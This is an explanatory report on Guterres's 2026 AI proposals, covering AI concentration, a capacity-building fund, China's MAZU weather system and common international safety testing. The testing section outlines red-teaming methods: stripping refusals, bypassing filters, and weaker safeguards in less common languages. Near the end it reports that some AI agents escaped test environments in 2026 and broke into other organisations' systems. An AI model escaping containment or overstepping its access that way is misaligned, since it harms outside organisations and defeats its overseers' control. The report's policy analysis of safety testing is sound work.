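| Global North | 28.8% |
| Japan | 24.7% |
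| Global South | 16.2% |
| Thailand | 13.4% |

The United Arab Emirates ranks first in AI use, with a share of 70.1 per cent in one report and 73.3 per cent in the other. The United States ranks 21st. The countries that use AI widely are evidently not always the ones that make it, since Singapore has almost twice the American rate of use and produced none of the leading models.

The gap between North and South is widening, as Guterres feared, but the South has many more people. If Microsoft weighted its averages by population, its figures imply that about two-thirds of the world's AI users live in the Global South. By a similar rough calculation, about 7 per cent live in the United States, which has received 72 per cent of the compute. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026) also contrasts users in nearly 150 countries with infrastructure that the United States and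 China largely control.

Microsoft's measure counts someone who asked a chatbot one question in three months the same as a programmer who works with AI all day. The gap in economic use between countries may therefore be larger than the gap between 28.8 and 16.2 per cent, especially where connections are slow or data is expensive.

### Who makes the rules?

Guterres's best-known sentence was about who governs AI, which is harder to measure than who makes or uses it. Countries can write rules for AI without producing frontier models. Liu and Turobov analysed 117 policy and regulatory documents from most of the 47 countries and territories in their study, and from the EU and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The EU's AI Act started to apply in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's review of that year's policy, even though Europe released only two of that year's notable models.

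Fewer countries and companies make some of the most important decisions. The US government uses export controls to limit which chips companies may sell to China, which affects how much AI other countries can build. The Scientific Panel found that developers largely set their own safety tests and risk limits. Outsiders often lack the information to check these decisions. In 2025, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models without their training code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose details such as model size or the amount of training data for some of their largest models.

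The US government and a few companies make several of the decisions that other countries have to accept, though no handful of actors writes all the rules.

### Does concentration make countries more unequal?

Guterres's warning about inequality is plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that production is concentrated. AI could widen the gap between countries mainly through productivity, jobs and trade.

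If AI makes workers more productive, countries that adopt it sooner should pull ahead economically. The adoption gap between countries is growing, but how much adoption raises incomes remains uncertain, and the Scientific Panel left that question open. The World Bank's list of constraints gives some reason to expect poorer countries to gain less, because a firm with unreliable power and few trained managers will get less from the same chatbot.

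Workers in poorer countries could lose jobs if companies in rich countries use AI for the customer service, data entry or routine programming they now buy from countries such as India and the Philippines. Poorer countries would also lose a source of foreign income. The mechanism is clear, but the employment studies the Panel compared came from the United States and Denmark, which mostly buy such services, so they provide little evidence about the workers who supply them.

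The evidence on trade is mixed. Users everywhere pay a few American companies for access to frontier models, and one of them, Anthropic, increased its annualised revenue from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. But the United States also spends heavily on imported hardware. World exports of AI-related goods doubled between 2014 and 2025 to $3.8 trillion, and Asia supplied 65 per cent of them, according to *US AI imports surge, report finds*, Insurance Business' summary of research by the insurer Allianz Trade. Malaysia, a middle-income country, is among the ten largest exporters. The category includes semiconductors and computing equipment in general, so the total overstates the trade that AI itself has created, but some developing countries in Asia are clearly earning money from the boom.

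Poorer countries elsewhere will find it hard to join them. Lokshin (2026), in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, used a trade model covering 85 countries to test whether those with cheap electricity could host data centres and sell computing power abroad. Hardware makes up most of the cost and sells at world prices, so the cost of producing compute differs by only 12 to 20 per cent between countries. Small problems with regulation, finance or trust can cancel out the benefit of cheap power. Lokshin concludes that the main obstacle is credibility, which includes stable rules, enforceable data protection and good political relations with buyers. This is a calculation rather than a record of actual trade, but it supports Guterres's view that the market will not spread production by itself.

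There is also good reason to doubt that inequality must grow. A country does not need to train a frontier model to benefit from one. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were the second most common type of notable release in 2025. Small models have also improved. According to Stanford HAI, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B does about as well as xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The World Bank recommends that developing countries adapt affordable "small AI" to particular tasks instead of building frontier models. This is strong evidence that useful AI can be cheap, but it does not show that poor countries will gain as much from it as rich ones.

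Early examples are encouraging but small. AI monitoring of fisheries has helped Kiribati recover about $2 million in illegal fishing fines, according to *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (Karim, 2026). Tonga is introducing AI tools so people can use government services in their own language.

The argument from falling prices is weaker than it was. AI chips have historically become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year, but the price of renting them rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026 because demand exceeded supply. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, warns that rising chip costs could price out researchers and scientists even in the United States. A university in a poor country would presumably be priced out sooner. Mobile data, however, is becoming more affordable. ITU found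 that in 2026 the median price in small island states and in landlocked developing countries met the target of 2 per cent of average income for the first time.

The adoption figures suggest that concentrated production is not the main thing keeping people in poor countries from using AI. People in many countries with little compute of their own use AI more than Americans do, while two-thirds of people in low-income countries cannot use an online chatbot. More chips would not help them until they had electricity, a phone and data they could afford. Local compute matters more to universities, companies and ministries that want to build or examine AI systems. Concentration also determines who receives the profits.

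## How would developing countries get AI capacity, and who would pay?

Most developing countries that want their own AI will have to adapt models that others have built. The data and people needed for this cost much more than the computing, which is fairly cheap. Guterres wants a $3 billion Global Fund for AI to pay for a basic level of capacity in the poorest countries, and a Network of Centres to share training and expertise. The Network has existed since July 2026, but the Fund is still a proposal.

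In *Technology that will shape the future of humanity* (2026), the official text of his Shanghai speech, Guterres said that every country should be able to shape AI "with its own skills, its own data, in its own languages". The UN General Assembly had endorsed the general aim in July 2024, when it adopted by consensus its first resolution on AI capacity-building, which China had proposed. The resolution encourages richer countries to help poorer ones but does not require anyone to pay.

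### Adapting a model to a new language

The Scientific Panel published a brief on capacity-building on 22 November 2026. Its members described three routes: using existing AI systems, running or adapting open models, and building new ones. They advised governments to choose based on the problem, their resources and their priorities, as Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reported. They also thought developers could adapt language models at "modest cost" by using open models, rented computing power and well-chosen local data.

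Developers first gather newspapers, broadcasts, schoolbooks and public documents, get permission to use them, and remove duplicates and bad machine translations. Many languages have little written material online, so teams also pay people to talk and others to transcribe the recordings. The African Next Voices project recorded about 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages of Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, with a $2.2 million grant from the Gates Foundation. If the grant covered all the work, each hour cost about $240 and each language about $120,000. One of the project's researchers, Vukosi Marivate, sits on the Scientific Panel and leads an African languages lab, according to IDRC, Canada's development research agency.

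Developers then continue training an open-weight model on the new text. As in its original training, the model learns to predict the next word fragment. Developers usually mix in some English or French so that the model retains what it learned earlier. They then train it on example questions and answers so that it follows instructions in the new language.

To save memory, developers often leave a model's original parameters unchanged and train a small addition to them. The parameters are arranged in large grids, and the usual method, LoRA, approximates the change to a grid by multiplying two much thinner ones. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096, which has about 16.8 million parameters, the thin grids could be 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096. Together they have about 131,000 parameters, less than 1 per cent as many.

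Even without this shortcut, the computing is affordable. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every word fragment, so an eight-billion-parameter model would need about 4.8 × 10¹⁹ operations to train on a billion fragments. One Nvidia H100 chip running at 40 per cent of its top speed could do that in a day and a half. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, the bill would be about $100. Failed runs and repeated experiments might multiply that a hundredfold, but the total would still be less than a tenth of what the African project spent on recordings for an average language.

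This cost difference helps explain the Panel's finding that data have the highest reuse value of any part of the system but receive the least investment. A university can use the same recordings again to adapt next year's model, by which time this year's adapted model will probably be out of date.

Native speakers have to do much of the testing that comes next, because a test translated from English will miss local names, crops, laws and insults. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* reports that the Panel found large performance gaps in many under-represented languages, and that in some of them users can get around a model's safety protections more easily. A health chatbot that refuses a dangerous request in English may therefore answer it in another language. The affected languages include African languages and Caribbean creoles, according to allAfrica's *UN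 Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

The Panel was too optimistic when it suggested that countries could "sidestep many AI risks" by building narrow systems or adapting open models. A narrow system that detects crop disease does avoid many of the dangers of a general chatbot, but an adapted chatbot still has most of them, and further training can weaken its safety protections even when the new text is harmless. A country that adapts a model therefore has to repeat the safety tests as well as the language tests.

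After that, the costs continue for as long as people use the system. A small model can run on a single advanced chip, which would cost about $26,000 a year to rent around the clock at the same assumed price. A national service would need many more chips, as well as staff to correct mistakes, add new vocabulary and test each update. Even a small team's salaries would probably exceed the rent for one chip.

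Language models are not always the best use of a small budget. The Panel found documented benefits from AI applications for specific tasks in health and agriculture, some of which, such as reading a medical scan, involve little language.

### What would the Fund pay for?

The idea of a global fund came from the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI in 2024. The body wanted to "put a floor under the AI divide", meaning every country should reach some minimum level. Governments did not agree to create one. In the Global Digital Compact, they only asked Guterres to develop voluntary financing options and submit them to the General Assembly, according to the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*.

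In the July 2025 United Nations report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (A/79/966), Guterres defined a "minimum irreducible" AI capacity made up of skills, computing power, data and models, along with a national AI strategy and cooperation with other countries. A country with this minimum could test AI in public services, advise its own lawmakers and take a useful part in international talks.

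Guterres sorted countries into five tiers. Those in tier 0, "AI nascent", have unreliable electricity and connections, few specialists and hardly any organised data. Those in tier 1 have some computing power in universities or government and are trying out AI in areas such as health and farming. Those in tier 4 develop their own large models. The Fund would mainly help countries move from tier 0 to tier 1, a step that private investors see as too unprofitable to support. It would give grants to projects that countries requested, and independent experts would assess the proposals.

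The report is less precise about costs. Guterres expected the minimum to be similar in size in every country but did not say how many chips, specialists or hours of recorded speech it includes. He also gave no total for the financing gap, so readers cannot check whether the proposed Fund would close it. The report has better evidence on who might miss out. In 2024, 59 per cent of UN members and 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy. African leaders had announced a $60 billion AI fund for their continent, but even if it covered all 54 African countries, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might get nothing from recently announced programmes.

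Governments and charities would provide most of the money. Guterres also suggested several less conventional sources:

| Option | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions from technology platforms | A group of companies donates 0.01–0.05% of the value of relevant transactions | Any company can refuse or leave |
| Contributions from digital asset exchanges | Cryptocurrency exchanges and similar services make small payments on transactions | Income would rise and fall with a volatile market |
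| AI development bonds | Investors pay now, and donor governments repay them over many years | The bonds bring money forward but donors still have to provide it |
| Debt swaps | Creditors cancel debt if the country invests an equivalent amount in AI capacity | The country may have more urgent uses for the money |
| Co-financing | Development banks add loans to the Fund's grants | Loans add to debt, and the poorest countries may earn too little from AI to repay them |

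Amazon, Apple and Alphabet, Google's parent company, had combined revenue of about $1.4 trillion in 2024. If the platform contribution were 0.05 per cent of that amount each year, it would raise nearly $700 million annually from these three companies alone, or almost $3 billion over four years. At 0.01 per cent, it would raise about $140 million a year.

As precedents for this idea, Guterres cited a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006, and the funds that many countries use to extend telephone and internet services. These precedents are weaker than they seem because governments generally make passengers or telecoms companies pay the charges, while technology companies would be free to ignore the AI version.

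### How far would $3 billion go?

Guterres's 2025 report put the Fund's initial size at between $1 billion and $3 billion, to be spent over two to four years. In New Delhi in February 2026, he set the target at $3 billion, which he called "less than one per cent" of one technology company's yearly revenue, UN News reported. This is true only of companies with revenue above $300 billion, such as Amazon ($638 billion in 2024), Apple ($391 billion) and Alphabet ($350 billion). The target would be 10 per cent of Anthropic's yearly revenue at its early 2026 rate.

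The Fund's target is far smaller than what the largest companies invest. In February 2026, Amazon said it expected to make about $200 billion in capital investments that year, much of it for AI. At that rate, it would spend the equivalent of the Fund's target in under six days.

Divided among about 130 developing countries, $3 billion comes to roughly $23 million each, or $4.6 million a year over five years. The developing countries' bloc in UN talks on AI has 134 members, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, so dividing the money among them would give each about $22 million.

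The Fund is unlikely to be split equally, because Guterres wants to start with the countries that have the least. The UN counts 92 members as least developed, landlocked developing or small island developing states. If only those countries received money, they would average about $33 million each from a $3 billion fund, or $11 million each from a $1 billion fund.

A country that spent a quarter of a $23 million share on hardware could buy about 140 advanced chips, assuming $40,000 per chip, including servers and networking. These would be enough for researchers to adapt models and for several ministries to run them, but far too few to train a frontier model. The rest of the money could pay for a national centre with a few dozen staff and for recordings in a dozen languages. Renting chips would avoid the large initial payment, but a fixed dollar budget would buy less whenever rental prices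 rose, as they did in early 2026.

So $3 billion is a plausible price for the 2025 report's modest aim of getting a group of very poor countries started. It would not make them independent of foreign suppliers, and it would run out. Guterres proposed that the Fund close once it had met its goals. After that, governments that could not afford the chips, electricity and salaries at the start would have to pay for them.

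### Has anyone agreed to pay?

In Shanghai, Guterres promised recommendations for the Fund. More than four months later, a UN News report carried by allAfrica still described the Fund as something he had proposed. He does not appear to have published the recommendations, and no government or company appears to have publicly pledged money. His successor may have to do most of the fundraising.

Voluntary funds can work. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which Guterres used as a model, has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002. Its average of about $2.8 billion a year is nearly the AI Fund's whole target. But donors to the health fund can count the people who receive treatment, while the results of a national AI strategy or a small computing centre are much harder to show. Guterres suggested releasing money only when countries meet agreed targets. That would reassure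 donors, but it could cut off the countries with the weakest administrations, which the AI Fund is supposed to help most.

Guterres also appealed to companies' self-interest, arguing that countries with AI capacity would become new markets. A company that believes this can already offer discounts or free computing time to the countries it finds most promising. It has less reason to pay into a common fund, which may spend the money on competitors' products or in places where the company will never have many customers.

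The many other AI programmes make fundraising harder. United Nations agencies already offer assessments, courses and advice on national strategies, while development banks, governments and charities have their own projects. In the 2025 report, Guterres warned that as such programmes multiply, they may duplicate work, compete with one another and leave countries with small pilots that nobody expands. A new fund could add to the crowding, but he described it as a complement to existing funds, which have limits. The UN's Joint Sustainable Development Goals Fund, for instance, has little AI expertise, struggles to raise private money and does not always pay governments directly.

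He proposed reducing duplication through a platform where funders would compare their plans, agree on common measures of success and find gaps. The platform would cost far less than the Fund and could start without it. But it would have no power over funders' budgets, so two donors could still open centres in the same capital.

### The Network of Centres

The Network of Centres lets countries help one another without waiting for the Fund. Saudi Arabia and Kenya organised the first talks. By February 2026, 14 countries had nominated institutions, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* (2026). Six are in Africa (Ethiopia, Guinea, Kenya, Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa) and five in Asia (China, India, Kazakhstan, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam). The others are Brazil, Slovakia, and Trinidad and Tobago. Only four of the 14 are among the least developed countries.

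The Network was launched in Geneva on 5 July, the day before the Global Dialogue opened. Representatives of 19 "countries and organizations" signed its cooperation framework, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *UN-promoted global AI network established in Geneva*. Twelve days later, Guterres said that over 20 countries had nominated centres. The two figures measure different things, since a government can nominate a university without anyone signing the framework on its behalf. More nominations may also have arrived after the launch. Some of the 19 signatories may be organisations, so fewer than 19 countries may have signed.

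Each member centre lists the services it can provide on an "offer sheet", and other centres can then request them. There seems to be no membership fee or minimum contribution. The Network's plans include training programmes, open computing infrastructure and shared knowledge. Its members are also preparing blueprints for countries that have no AI centre yet.

Training is the most developed part so far. A Saudi centre offers women around the world a standalone 26-hour online course that leads to an introductory Microsoft certificate. In its first year, 29,000 women registered and 6,000 from 86 countries finished. The centre's director put the completion rate at 89 per cent, presumably counting only women who began the course, since 6,000 is 21 per cent of those who registered. Kenya has used the programme to train over 300 women in its foreign ministry. India offers foreign officials about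 10,000 funded training places a year, some of them in AI.

Courses like these can help an official use AI at work or question a supplier, but they do not produce engineers who could adapt a model to Wolof or Amharic. Developing those engineers takes years of practice and jobs that give them a reason to stay. A centre with no budget for salaries may train people who then leave for richer countries. An offer sheet also depends on what the stronger members have to spare, so if nobody offers computing time, the members that most need it cannot get it through the Network.

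### MAZU, the example from Shanghai

Guterres's favourite example in Shanghai was MAZU, a Chinese system that warns of dangerous weather. He gave a second speech, about MAZU, on the day of the opening ceremony, published as *Early-warning systems are the most cost-effective protection against climate disaster* (2026). He called MAZU a "fantastic AI instrument" and said China had built its tools with other developing countries as partners, using their data, so that those countries could issue their own warnings.

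MAZU, which the China Meteorological Administration launched in July 2025, combines AI forecasting models with data from Chinese weather satellites and from local radar and weather stations. Conventional forecasters use supercomputers to solve equations for the movement of the atmosphere, whereas an AI model learns from past weather. One such model forecasts the next day's weather for the whole world in 1.4 seconds, about a ten-thousandth of the time the older method takes, according to Sixth Tone's *China’s Sea Goddess Has a New Job* (2026). A weather service with a small budget can therefore forecast more often.

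The most detailed account of MAZU in use concerns Djibouti. China donated a version for cities in July 2025, and its experts added a module for the port, where sudden gusts and heavy rain had endangered dockworkers. The system warns port managers and workers up to 24 hours ahead. An upgrade in July 2026 extended forecasts to three days and improved their resolution from 9 to 3 kilometres. The head of Djibouti's weather agency praised its accuracy in Xinhua's *China's AI-driven MAZU platform boosts Africa's weather forecasting amid climate change* (2026), a report from Chinese state media.

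Seven countries had the full system in daily operation in July, according to Peng (2026), in *China’s AI weather warning system Mazu expanding across Global South*: Pakistan, Djibouti, Ethiopia, Jordan, Mongolia, the Solomon Islands and Sri Lanka. But at least two of them were evidently still setting it up. In August an Ethiopian official told Xinhua that his institute was only "starting to operationalize" MAZU. Sri Lanka received its MAZU equipment on 1 November and expected to put it into service by the end of the year, according to Global Times' *China’s Mazu early weather warning box makes global debut* (2026).

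The same caution applies to the cloud version. *China's AI weather agent being deployed globally* (Wang, 2026) reported in June that more than 40 national weather agencies were already using it, while Peng said 40 countries had tested it. By November the number testing it had risen to 58, and eight countries had the full system. China has promised to help 30 countries use MAZU over the next five years, according to the Associated Press of Pakistan's *China to extend AI-powered meteorological early warning system to 30 countries* (2026).

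China can also deliver the system quickly. On 26 August, an avalanche of ice and rock caused a deadly debris flow on the Nepalese border. China had a version for Nepal ready within three days, according to Chu and Zhang (2026) in *China delivers customized version of MAZU intelligent meteorological early warning system*. This version came too late to warn of the debris flow but helped with the relief effort.

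All this is good evidence that MAZU works abroad and that some weather agencies want it. There is much less evidence that it has saved lives or that its forecasts are better than the ones these countries had before. AI models can be less accurate than conventional ones for record-breaking weather because they have few past examples to learn from. They also struggle with local weather in mountains. Niu Zeyi, who led the development of one of MAZU's models, told Sixth Tone that human forecasters still have to combine AI predictions with observations and their own judgement.

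Guterres set his own conditions for such systems, starting with better observations, since AI "cannot compensate for missing data". Africa has fewer weather stations that meet the basic international standard than some individual European countries. He also said that countries must be able to run and maintain the systems themselves, and that warnings must reach people in languages they understand. WMO's *Turning Flood Alerts into Community Action in Djibouti* describes a separate project in which the local Red Crescent has drawn up a plan for what residents should do when a flood warning arrives. MAZU does not replace that work, because even a perfect forecast does little for people who do not hear it or have nowhere to go.

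### Dependence, and whether electricity should come first

MAZU also illustrates the objection that capacity-building may make poor countries more dependent on their suppliers. The newest version is a box that can run without a cloud connection, so forecasts can continue during an internet outage or a dispute over a cloud contract. But the satellites, models and upgrades still come from China. Ethiopian specialists have learned to manage the platform, but that doesn't mean they can rebuild it or examine how its models reach their predictions.

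American companies can create the same dependence. In the 2025 report, Guterres suggested that companies provide services cheaply "in exchange for access to emerging markets and talent pools". A ministry that builds its systems on free computing credits may face a large bill when the credits run out, and switching providers takes money and skilled staff. In a statement about the July report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, Guterres's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, warned that AI can leave communities "dependent on systems built without them in mind".

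Open-weight models are a partial answer. Once a country has downloaded one, the developer cannot take it back or raise its price, and local engineers can test and change it. But the country still needs foreign chips and will want newer models later. Its best protection is probably to have its own data, tests and trained staff, which are the hardest things to replace. It can then switch between American and Chinese models without starting again. Grant agreements could give the recipient country rights over any data that a project collects.

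A more basic objection is that many poor countries should spend the money on electricity and internet access first. Most people in low-income countries are offline and cannot use a chatbot, even one in their language. The 2025 report counts reliable energy and connections as part of what AI needs, but $23 million is too little to build a national grid, and the Fund would achieve very little if it tried to pay for everything.

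However, people can benefit from AI without using it themselves. A weather office needs reliable power and a connection in only one building to warn farmers and fishing crews by radio. A clinic with solar panels might use a small model to read scans for patients who have never been online. In countries with the weakest infrastructure, the Fund would do the most good by paying for such public services and for language data that will keep its value until more people are connected. Chatbots for the general public could wait, as could large national data centres, which would compete with homes and hospitals for scarce electricity.

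## What would common international safety testing look like?

Under common safety testing, testers in different countries would examine frontier models by comparable methods, and governments could rely on one another's results. This is what Guterres's line in the Shanghai speech, "Systems that cross borders need standards that cross borders," would mean in practice. Today companies do most of the testing by their own methods, and the legal duties that apply to a model differ from country to country. In November 2026, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres expanded on the line by proposing a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework.

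### Testing, risk assessment and responsibility

In Shanghai, Guterres asked for common approaches to testing, risk assessment and responsibility without explaining how they differ. Testing measures what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. Risk assessment uses those measurements to judge the likely harm. Responsibility concerns who must act on that judgement and who is liable if it is wrong.

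Suppose testers find that a model can complete 60 per cent of a set of hacking exercises. A government might tolerate the model if only vetted security firms can use it, but not if anyone can download it. A country whose hospitals run old software also has more to fear from the model than a country with well-defended networks. Two governments could therefore accept the same test result and still set different limits, which makes common testing politically easier than common rules.

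Responsibility is harder to share because liability law is mostly national. The EU's revised product liability rules cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but only individuals can claim under them. If a European company's AI agent emptied the accounts of a bank in Barbados, the bank would have to sue under other law and might need a European court to enforce a Barbadian judgment.

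Guterres also makes an economic argument, warning in Geneva that a patchwork of incompatible rules raises costs and protects no one. Five months earlier, in New Delhi, he had urged countries to align their tests and risk measures so that a local start-up could expand worldwide, according to National Herald's *UN chief calls for global interoperability to mitigate AI fragmentation risks* (2026). Having to document the same system in several ways is harder on small companies than on large ones because they have fewer people to do it.

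### How testers examine a frontier model

Testers first choose which dangers to look for. Frontier developers usually test whether a model could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and whether it could act outside human control. Specialists break each danger into steps and ask which step stops most people today. A model that gets amateurs past that step could add far more danger than one that only repeats a textbook.

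The cheapest way to measure capability is a set of exam questions, which a computer can mark in minutes. Testers learn more from practical tasks, in which they give the model tools and a copy of a computer network, cut off from the real internet, and record how far it gets. Trials with people cost the most. One group attempts a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task with the model's help. A second group attempts the same task with only ordinary internet searches, and the difference between their results shows how much the model adds.

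Testers also have to draw out the model's full abilities. A model that refuses dangerous requests looks harmless, so developers often test a version without the refusals and give it the best tools they have. A success proves that the model can do something, but even with these measures, a failure may only mean that the testers did not find the right approach.

The developer then compares the results with a threshold, ideally one set beforehand. A model that crosses the threshold should get stronger protections or be released later. The evidence is often unclear when a model is close to the threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for help with weapons, although it had not confirmed this.

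Next, testers try to bypass the model's protections by prompting it to answer requests it would normally refuse and by getting requests past its filters. They record how much time and skill each success takes. They also check how well the company guards the model's parameters, since a thief could remove the refusals with further training. Anyone can do the same to an open-weight model without stealing it, so its capability matters more than its refusals.

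Finally, the developer publishes a report, often called a system card, and may give government testers a fuller version. It then usually decides for itself whether to release the model. Testing should continue after release, because users attach new tools that can make an old model more capable.

### Why two testers can disagree about the same model

At each of these steps, testers make choices that change the result. OpenAI reported in 2024 that its GPT-4 model solved from 2.7 to 28.3 per cent of one set of programming problems, depending on the supporting software testers used with it.

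The number of attempts matters as much. If a model succeeds at a task 5 per cent of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is 40 per cent for ten attempts and over 99 per cent for a hundred. A tester who allows one attempt could therefore truthfully report that the model nearly always fails, while a tester who allows a hundred could report that it nearly always succeeds. The hundred-attempt result is more relevant if an attacker can retry many times at little cost, and the single-attempt result is more relevant if the task allows only one try.

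Chance also adds uncertainty when a test is small. A model that solves 20 of 50 tasks scores 40 per cent, with a usual margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. If a second institute scored the same model at 50 per cent on another 50 tasks, that would not show that the first institute was wrong.

Government testers have met these problems in practice. In 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes jointly tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B and found that small differences in method can affect the results. The tests covered fairly harmless subjects, such as general knowledge and performance in several languages. Tests of dangerous abilities are harder to compare because institutes keep many of the details secret.

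Companies also set different thresholds. In the 2025 versions of their frameworks, OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical risk was meaningful help to novices with basic training. Anthropic's was significant help to people with a basic technical background, and Google DeepMind's referred to actors with low to medium resources and to harm on a severe scale. If one company reports that its model is below its threshold and another reports that its model is above its own, their reports don't show which model is more dangerous.

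A common test report could remove much of this confusion, even without a common threshold for what counts as too dangerous. It would state the exact version of the model, the tools and computing budget, the number of attempts, whether the protections were on, how the testers scored the answers, and the margin of error. Little of this is a trade secret, and governments could agree on it long before they agreed on a threshold.

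### One model, four sets of rules

The legal differences are as large as the technical ones. For example, an American company with annual revenue above $500 million might train a model using 2 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and want to sell it worldwide.

| Place | What brings the model under the rules | Dangers the rules focus on | Can a regulator stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Training with more than 10²⁵ operations | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, large-scale manipulation | Yes, once it is on the market |
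| United States | California's law, for training with more than 10²⁶ operations | Events that kill or seriously injure over 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage | California can seek fines but does not license models |
| China | Offering a service to the public | Mostly illegal, discriminatory or politically forbidden content | Yes, before and after launch |
| A small state with no testing body | Usually nothing specific to frontier models | None specifically | Only through general laws or its own purchasing |

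In the EU, the company must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains how to do this and in many cases calls for outside evaluators. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test the model or appoint experts to do so, and order the company to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

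These are the strongest powers any government outside China has over frontier models, but they have two gaps. A company does not need the Commission's approval to release a model, so a dangerous one could reach the public before officials have examined it. The Act also exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, so the Commission may have no power over accidents inside a company's laboratory.

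In the United States, California's law, which took effect in January 2026, requires the company to publish its safety framework and a report on the new model, and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law lets the company choose its own tests and limits. Federal arrangements are voluntary. American technology executives agreed to a code of conduct on AI safety in September, as The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) noted. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies had promised to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The auditors could produce comparable evidence only if someone tells them to use the same methods.

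Chinese regulators require a security assessment and registration before a company offers a generative AI service to the public. Under a national standard in force since November 2025, providers build a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it is supposed to refuse. These are clear pass marks, which neither the EU nor California has, but they mainly concern what a model says, so a model could pass and still be very good at breaking into computers. Chinese guidance covers such dangers mainly through voluntary frameworks. The leading American companies do not officially offer their chatbots in mainland China, so this regime mostly tests Chinese models before they spread abroad.

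The model then becomes available in a small Caribbean state. Officials there can read the reports the company published for California, but not the confidential papers it sent to Brussels. Perhaps nobody has tested the model in the local creole or with the software the country's banks use. Caribbean ministers endorsed a regional AI policy roadmap on 18 June 2026, according to CPA UK's *Outcome Statement on Responsible AI and Parliamentary Actions in the Caribbean*. A roadmap can help governments coordinate, but it doesn't provide a laboratory for testing models.

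### Institutes, technical standards and company promises

Common testing could build on what governments already have. At Britain's Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, governments and companies agreed that states would take a larger part in evaluating models before and after release, according to TechRepublic's *UK AI Safety Summit*. Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes at about the same time. Both governments have since dropped "safety" from the names. Britain's is now the AI Security Institute, and America's became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025.

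Nine countries and the EU formed an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. The countries were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The network has run several joint exercises, including tests of AI agents and of models in less common languages. These are the closest thing to common testing that exists, but most institutes can examine an unreleased model only if the company lets them. The network's membership is also narrow. Kenya was the only African founder, and China, which set up its own AI safety association in 2025, was not a founder.

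Technical standards reach more countries but cover testing in less depth. ITU's recommendation F.748.44 deals with how to benchmark foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots and other products. If testers organised their benchmarks the same way, their scores would be easier to compare. But a benchmark standard does not specify which capabilities are dangerous, and ITU recommendations are binding only if a government or a customer adopts them.

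The best-known AI standard from ISO and IEC, two international bodies that write industrial standards, is ISO/IEC 42001. It describes how an organisation should manage AI, for example by assigning duties, keeping records and reviewing risks. An outside auditor can certify that a company follows the standard, which shows that the company has a process for dealing with risks but does not show whether a particular model is safe. Such standards commonly take about three years to write, long enough for several generations of frontier models to be released and replaced.

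Company frameworks are the most detailed of the existing pieces and the easiest to change. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen developers promised to test their own models by attacking them, protect the parameters and publish frameworks for severe risks, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). But each company can still rewrite its limits. In 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections. Its reasoning is understandable, since a careful company gains little by holding back while others go ahead. It is also a good argument for common baselines, because without them one reckless developer could lead several careful ones to weaken their protections.

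### What Guterres proposed at Bridgetown

The request became more specific in the autumn. On 16 September Guterres warned that "the world cannot afford a race to the bottom on AI safety", according to AsiaOne's *UN chief urges global AI co-operation* (2026). At the General Assembly that month, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a one-day AI safety summit in Bridgetown. Xinhua's *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (2026) reported that more than 250 people attended from governments, technology companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society.

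Guterres's case grew stronger in mid-2026, when some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI agents got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' computer systems, as the companies disclosed. He may have had this in mind when he told the summit that AI systems were behaving in ways "even their developers did not always anticipate". His earlier wording in Shanghai, about systems that cross borders, suggests products on sale, but a model that escapes during testing can also do harm abroad. Common standards would therefore have to cover how companies contain a model during a test, as well as what they measure.

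Reports of the proposal differ on how much he asked for. allAfrica's copy of the UN News report quotes him calling on governments to "begin discussions" on the framework. An AFP news agency article in The Express Tribune quotes him asking them "to develop within the next year" such a framework, a deadline Xinhua also reported. Both are direct quotations from the same day, so the deadline is genuine and UN News chose the milder request. The two requests are compatible if governments start talking now and finish by November 2027. According to Xinhua, whose account gives no date, he told the Security Council the next day only that governments should be "working toward" a framework.

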